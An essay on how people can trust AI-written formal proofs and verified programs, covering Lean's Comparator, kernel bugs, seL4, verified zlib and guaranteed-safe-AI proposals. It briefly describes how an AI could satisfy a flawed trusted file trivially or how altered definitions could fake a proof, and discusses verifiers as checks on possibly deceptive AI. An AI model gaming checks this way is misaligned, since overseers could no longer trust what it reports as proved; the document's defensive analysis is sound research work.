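People can check a summary of a proof or program by sampling its claims. If they check 300 claims chosen at random and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the claims are wrong, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A sample of 300 is enough whether the proof has 76,000 lines or 17 million. But a tree of summaries for the shorter proof would contain about 25,000 of them, so a 1% error rate would still mean about 250 mistakes. A random sample would also probably include none of the 21 summaries in the top three levels, so it makes sense to check all of those and sample the rest.

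There are far fewer ways to check a model's account of why it tried a lemma. There is no passage of code to compare it with, and a model of that size is too large for compact proofs. Researchers can still test particular influences on the choice. If the stated reason is a symmetry in the problem, they can change the problem to remove the symmetry and see whether the model still tries the lemma. They would have to run both versions many times, because a model may choose differently each time it is given the same problem.

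## Is it enough to understand what was proved, and not how?

For some purposes, people can let the kernel check the proof and read only the statement that was proved or, for a program, its specification. The proof can then be any length, but the statement has to be short enough to read and has to mean what its readers think it means.

### Four questions about an AI-written proof

In his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard explains the four questions that the Lean and Mathlib communities later answered for the Riemann proof.

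Buzzard first asks whether the Lean statement matches the theorem as people understand it. OpenAI's October 2026 release included Lean code for 290 theorems, but in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the main theorem of the paper, and OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4.

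Even when the statement is the right one, its definitions can be long. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of code that Mathlib does not yet contain. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what that theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is Axiom's proof of it. If someone had defined one of the groups wrongly, the list would probably be incomplete, so the theorem would be false and could not have been proved.

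The code must also compile, and checking that it does can take a very large computer. Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's last theorem in 13 million lines, and Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory trying to compile it. He refused to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Buzzard also asks whether the code proves the theorem as stated. A file can change a definition or add an axiom, so that a theorem named `riemannHypothesis` establishes something else. Lean's *Comparator* is a tool for catching this. The person who wants the proof writes the statement in a trusted file and leaves the proof blank, and the AI supplies a second file with the same statement and a proof. Comparator builds both in a sandbox, which keeps the code away from the rest of the computer. It then checks that every definition used in the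 statement is the same in both files, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it.

Comparator cannot check whether the trusted file states the intended problem. Suppose the file requires the AI to fill in a proposition P, meant to be "true" or "false", and to prove that the Riemann hypothesis holds exactly when P does. The AI can define P as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator's documentation therefore requires a further check, possibly by a person, whenever the AI supplies a definition.

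The last question is whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, explains that the kernel had failed to check one part of certain definitions. A week-old version of nanoda also accepted the proof, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

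*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new Lean command that checks a proof with the official kernel and four others. One of the four is con-leche, the verified checker that people ran on the Riemann proof. Claude wrote con-leche and the proof that it is consistent, and Joachim Breitner heavily supervised the work. That proof does not cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program, so Breitner used AI to translate the checker into another language, Rust, with a proof that the translation follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug is unlikely to affect both versions in the same way.

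Checking a proof with more kernels does not reveal that the wrong statement was proved. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated it by using subtraction where it should have used equality. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. The primes 3 and 3, which sum to 6, therefore satisfied the misstated version for every even number from 6 up, including 20. All six kernel checks accepted the proof.

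### Reading the Riemann statement

The Riemann proof does well on Buzzard's first question. Artificial Wasteland counts about twenty lines that a person has to read, including the statements about Dirichlet L-functions. The Riemann hypothesis itself takes two lines in Mathlib. They assert that any complex number s has real part ½ if it meets three conditions:

| Condition in Lean | Meaning | What happens without it |
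|---|---|---|
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | s is a zero of the zeta function | The statement becomes false, because it covers numbers that are not zeros |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on | The statement becomes false, because −2 is a zero |
| `s ≠ 1` | s is not 1 | Nothing changes, as it happens |

The third condition is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, while every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Mathlib's construction happens to give about −0.977 there. David Loeffler, who built it with Michael Stoll, left the condition out when he first announced a formal statement, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. Loeffler and Stoll explain in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) that if the arbitrary value had been 0, the statement without the condition would have been false for a reason unrelated to the primes.

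A single symbol matters in the statements about L-functions. Two of these statements cover only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. The character that is 1 on odd numbers and 0 on even ones has the L-function 1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ + …, which equals (1 − 2⁻ˢ) times the zeta function. The first factor is zero whenever 2ˢ = 1, at points about 9.06 apart on the line where the real part is 0. If someone changed "0 < real part" to "0 ≤ real part", these zeros would count, and the statement would be false.

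The kernel gives some protection against a mistake of this kind, since a false statement has no valid proof. Mistakes that make a statement trivial are more dangerous because they make it easier to prove. Changing the 0 to a 1 would restrict the same statement to zeros whose real part is both above and below 1. No number satisfies that, so Lean would accept a one-line proof. Replacing the zeta function with one that is never zero would have the same effect. Comparator would catch the replaced function because it compares definitions with Mathlib's. It would catch the changed number only if someone had already written the correct statement in the trusted file.

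Readers also need to know that `riemannZeta` is the zeta function, but they don't have to study how Mathlib constructs it. Mathlib proves that the function equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of s is above 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard theorem, only one function has both properties, apart from its value at 1, so they provide a short test of the definition. The sporadic groups have no equally short test, which is partly why nobody has finished checking them.

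The original proof and Sernau's shorter editions share the same file of statements, but a small doubt remains about whether they prove the same thing, because they use different versions of Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland found that the main definitions match but some lower-level ones differ, and he has not formally checked that the versions are equivalent.

### An operating system with a proof

Engineers have relied on specifications in this way for longer than mathematicians have. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with one another. Such a core is also called a kernel, but it has nothing to do with the kernel of a proof assistant. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that seL4's C code always does what its specification requires, and believed that nobody had done this before for a complete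 general-purpose operating-system kernel. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, from the research group behind seL4, gives most of the sizes at that time:

| Part | Size in 2009 |
|---|---|
| C code | 8,700 lines, of which the proof covered 7,500 |
| Assembly code | 600 lines, which the proof did not cover |
| Abstract specification | about 4,900 lines |
| Proof | 200,000 lines, or roughly 3,500 printed pages |

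By 2015 the proof files had grown to about 500,000 lines. Someone who reads only the specification avoids all of them, but the specification's 4,900 lines are more than half the length of the C code. The specification is easier to follow than the code because it describes what each operation does but not how. For example, the C code has a detailed procedure for choosing which program to run next, while the abstract specification allows any program that is ready. Even so, a person could not take in the specification at a glance as they could the Riemann hypothesis.

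One solution is to prove shorter statements about the specification. For example, the seL4 team has proved that the system enforces its security boundaries and, on some processors, that it does not leak information between programs. A customer who cares only about those properties can start by reading those statements.

The proof also rests on assumptions about things outside the C code. Trustworthy Systems lists the assembly code, the hardware, and the management of the processor's caches. seL4 also lists the code that starts the machine and DMA, which lets devices write directly to memory. The original proof also assumed that the compiler was correct. Heiser (2026) describes a separate tool that now proves that the compiled program behaves as the verified C code does, which removes that assumption on the processors the tool supports.

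An assumption can fail even when the verified code is correct. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a set of slides, describes how a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved the result correct. The central theorem is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a researcher tested the program with unusual inputs and found no memory errors in the application code in 105 million runs. The researcher did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in the runtime, the code that every compiled Lean program relies on. The other was in a part of the program that had no specification, and it let an attacker crash the program.

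The theorem about compression is also an example of how much a short specification can leave out. A program that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. Users would notice that fault at once, but they might not notice a missing requirement about an unusual input.

### From verified programs to verified AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed applying this approach to advanced AI in *Provably safe systems* (2023). Neural networks are good at learning tasks, but it is hard to prove anything about their billions of numerical parameters, so Tegmark and Omohundro suggest using the network only to discover a method. Interpretability tools would extract what the network had learned and turn it into ordinary code, and an AI would search for a proof that the code meets a safety specification. A simple, trusted program would check the proof, and people would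 run the code instead of the network.

Under this plan, people would not have to understand the code or the proof. They also would not have to trust the AI that wrote them, because even a deceptive AI can't get a correct checker to accept an invalid proof. This avoids the problem with self-explanations, which people may believe whether or not they are faithful.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, describes a broader framework with three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. Nobody has to turn the network into readable code, since the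 verifier could instead check each action or plan before the AI carries it out.

For example, suppose the specification for a warehouse robot is that it must never be moving when it touches a person. In the world model, the robot travels at up to 2 metres per second, its brakes respond after 0.1 seconds and then slow it by 2 metres per second every second, and people walk no faster than 1.5 metres per second. The robot needs at most 1.1 seconds and 1.2 metres to stop, and a person can walk 1.65 metres in that time. If the robot brakes whenever someone comes within 3 metres, it stops before they touch, because together they cover at most 2.85 metres.

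Anyone can read this world model and ask whether it is true. It is false for a child who runs at 3 metres per second and covers 3.3 metres while the robot brakes. The calculation is still valid, but the robot could hit the child. A reader is more likely to spot this error in the sentence about walking speed than in the robot's code.

### How far researchers have turned networks into programs

Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues tested the extraction step in *Opening the AI black box* (2024). Their system, MIPS, works on small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and update a list of numbers that serves as memory. For example, a network that adds two binary numbers has to store whether to carry a 1.

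MIPS first simplifies the trained network and looks for a pattern in the values the network's memory takes. If the values fall on a regular grid, MIPS replaces them with whole numbers, so the network becomes a table that gives the next state and the output for each state and input. MIPS then searches for short formulas that reproduce the table. For binary addition with digits a and b and carry c, the output is the remainder when a + b + c is divided by 2, and the new carry is 1 if the sum is at least 2. MIPS then writes the formulas as a Python program.

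The researchers tried MIPS on 62 simple tasks, and it produced a correct program for 32. The language model GPT-4 solved 30 when asked to write a program directly. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not, and both failed on 19. MIPS doesn't depend on human code, which is an advantage if a network has learned something that no person knows. But it needs the network's memory to have a simple structure, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the memory of a large language model would fit on a small grid.

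Later work has moved to transformers, mostly ones built to be easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained models in which almost all the connection weights are zero. One model had to close a piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers could trace the whole method through a handful of components. Two early neurons detect the quotation mark and whether it is single or double, and a later attention step copies that information to the end of the text. Such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of similar ability. *Weights to Code* (2026) also restricts the transformer's design, so that some parts only move information and others only do arithmetic. It then extracts programs for simple algorithmic tasks.

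These are real programs or circuits that people can read, but none comes from a network that can hold a conversation or prove a theorem. There may be no short program that encodes a language model's knowledge of millions of facts. If so, extraction would produce another text too large to read, although a proof about that text could still be useful.

AI has advanced much faster at writing verified programs directly. The verified zlib and con-leche both came with proofs, and nobody had to extract either program from a network's parameters. When ordinary code can do a task, writing the program directly makes the hardest step in Tegmark and Omohundro's plan unnecessary. But for tasks such as recognising a pedestrian or judging whether a message is a threat, nobody knows how to write ordinary code that does as well as a network.

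### Can people read the specification?

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that it may only move the reading problem from the proof to the specification and the world model. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), stresses that a proof is about a model, so its guarantee holds in the physical world only as far as the model is accurate. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require predicting its effects on the human body, and biologists have no model that can do this.

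Specifications raise a similar problem. "Never touch a person while moving" is easy to state because it concerns positions and speeds. "Do not harm anyone" would require defining harm, what counts as causing it and how much risk is acceptable. A full definition might run to thousands of pages, and an exception on one page could override a rule on another. The seL4 team has a milder version of this problem. Trustworthy Systems compares a specification to a contract, which may include things people didn't mean or leave out things they did.

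Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply that a specification does not have to cover everything people value. It can rule out particular disasters and leave the rest to other methods. The world model can also be deliberately cautious. A DNA-printing machine could refuse every sequence that is not on an approved list, which requires no model of the human body. But the machine could not print a new vaccine until someone added it to the list. People can often shorten a specification by forbidding more, but this makes the system less useful.

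Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to help people write world models and check them. Part of their case looks stronger than it did in 2024, because AI can now write proofs much faster. The original seL4 proofs took about 20 person-years, while Claude wrote its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's last theorem in 11 days. But that theorem has a short statement that mathematicians had agreed on for centuries. If an AI writes a world model of a million lines, people will have to rely on summaries of it, and the kernel can't check whether the model matches the world. People can only compare the model's predictions with what happens, and that comparison will be weakest for rare disasters, where they most need the guarantee.

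Monitoring can reduce this risk. If the robot's sensors detect someone moving faster than the world model allows, the robot can slow down until an engineer corrects the model. This works when the system can detect the failure in time and has a safe state to return to. A parked robot is safe, but a system can't undo releasing a pathogen or publishing a secret.

The objection is therefore much weaker for a robot, a compression program or an operating system than for a general assistant that can advise, persuade and write code for anyone. The proposals could still make such an assistant safer by restricting what it can do through particular machines, but they don't yet include a readable specification of how it should behave in a conversation.

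### When the statement is enough

A mathematician who wants to use a theorem in another proof needs only its statement. After seeing Anthropic's proof of Fermat's last theorem, Buzzard concluded that AI-written formal proofs are now robust enough for others to build on, even though nobody can read all 13 million lines. A company that runs seL4 on suitable hardware can likewise rely on its specification without reading the proof. If someone replaces a proof with a shorter one, as Sernau did for the Riemann hypothesis, users of the theorem don't have to change anything.

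Extending a system takes more knowledge, because a new feature may break something that the old proof relied on. Klein and colleagues describe two additions to seL4. One was an operation that combined a short sequence of existing ones, and updating the proof took less than a person-week. The other added a kind of permission that disappears after a single use. It changed less than 5% of the code, but it broke assumptions throughout the proof about how permissions are created and deleted. Repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort. Only someone who knew what the proof depended on could have predicted that such a small code change would require so much work.

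AI should make that kind of repair easier, since it can keep revising a proof until the kernel accepts it. This works as long as the statement being proved stays the same. If the AI can't find a proof for the extended system, someone has to decide whether to change the code, weaken the specification or add an assumption, and each choice affects users differently.

When the specification itself is at fault, repairing the program also requires understanding it. The zlib bug that let an attacker crash the program did not contradict any theorem, so no kernel could have detected it. An engineer had to work out what the program did with the bad input and what it should have done. The proof can help by ruling out the verified parts as the cause.

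A proof helps least when a system no longer meets the proof's assumptions. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack in which one program works out another's secrets from small differences in processor timing. The seL4 proofs do not cover timing, so they remained valid but could not show whether a particular system was exposed. To find out, engineers had to study how programs share the processor's caches, which the specification left out.
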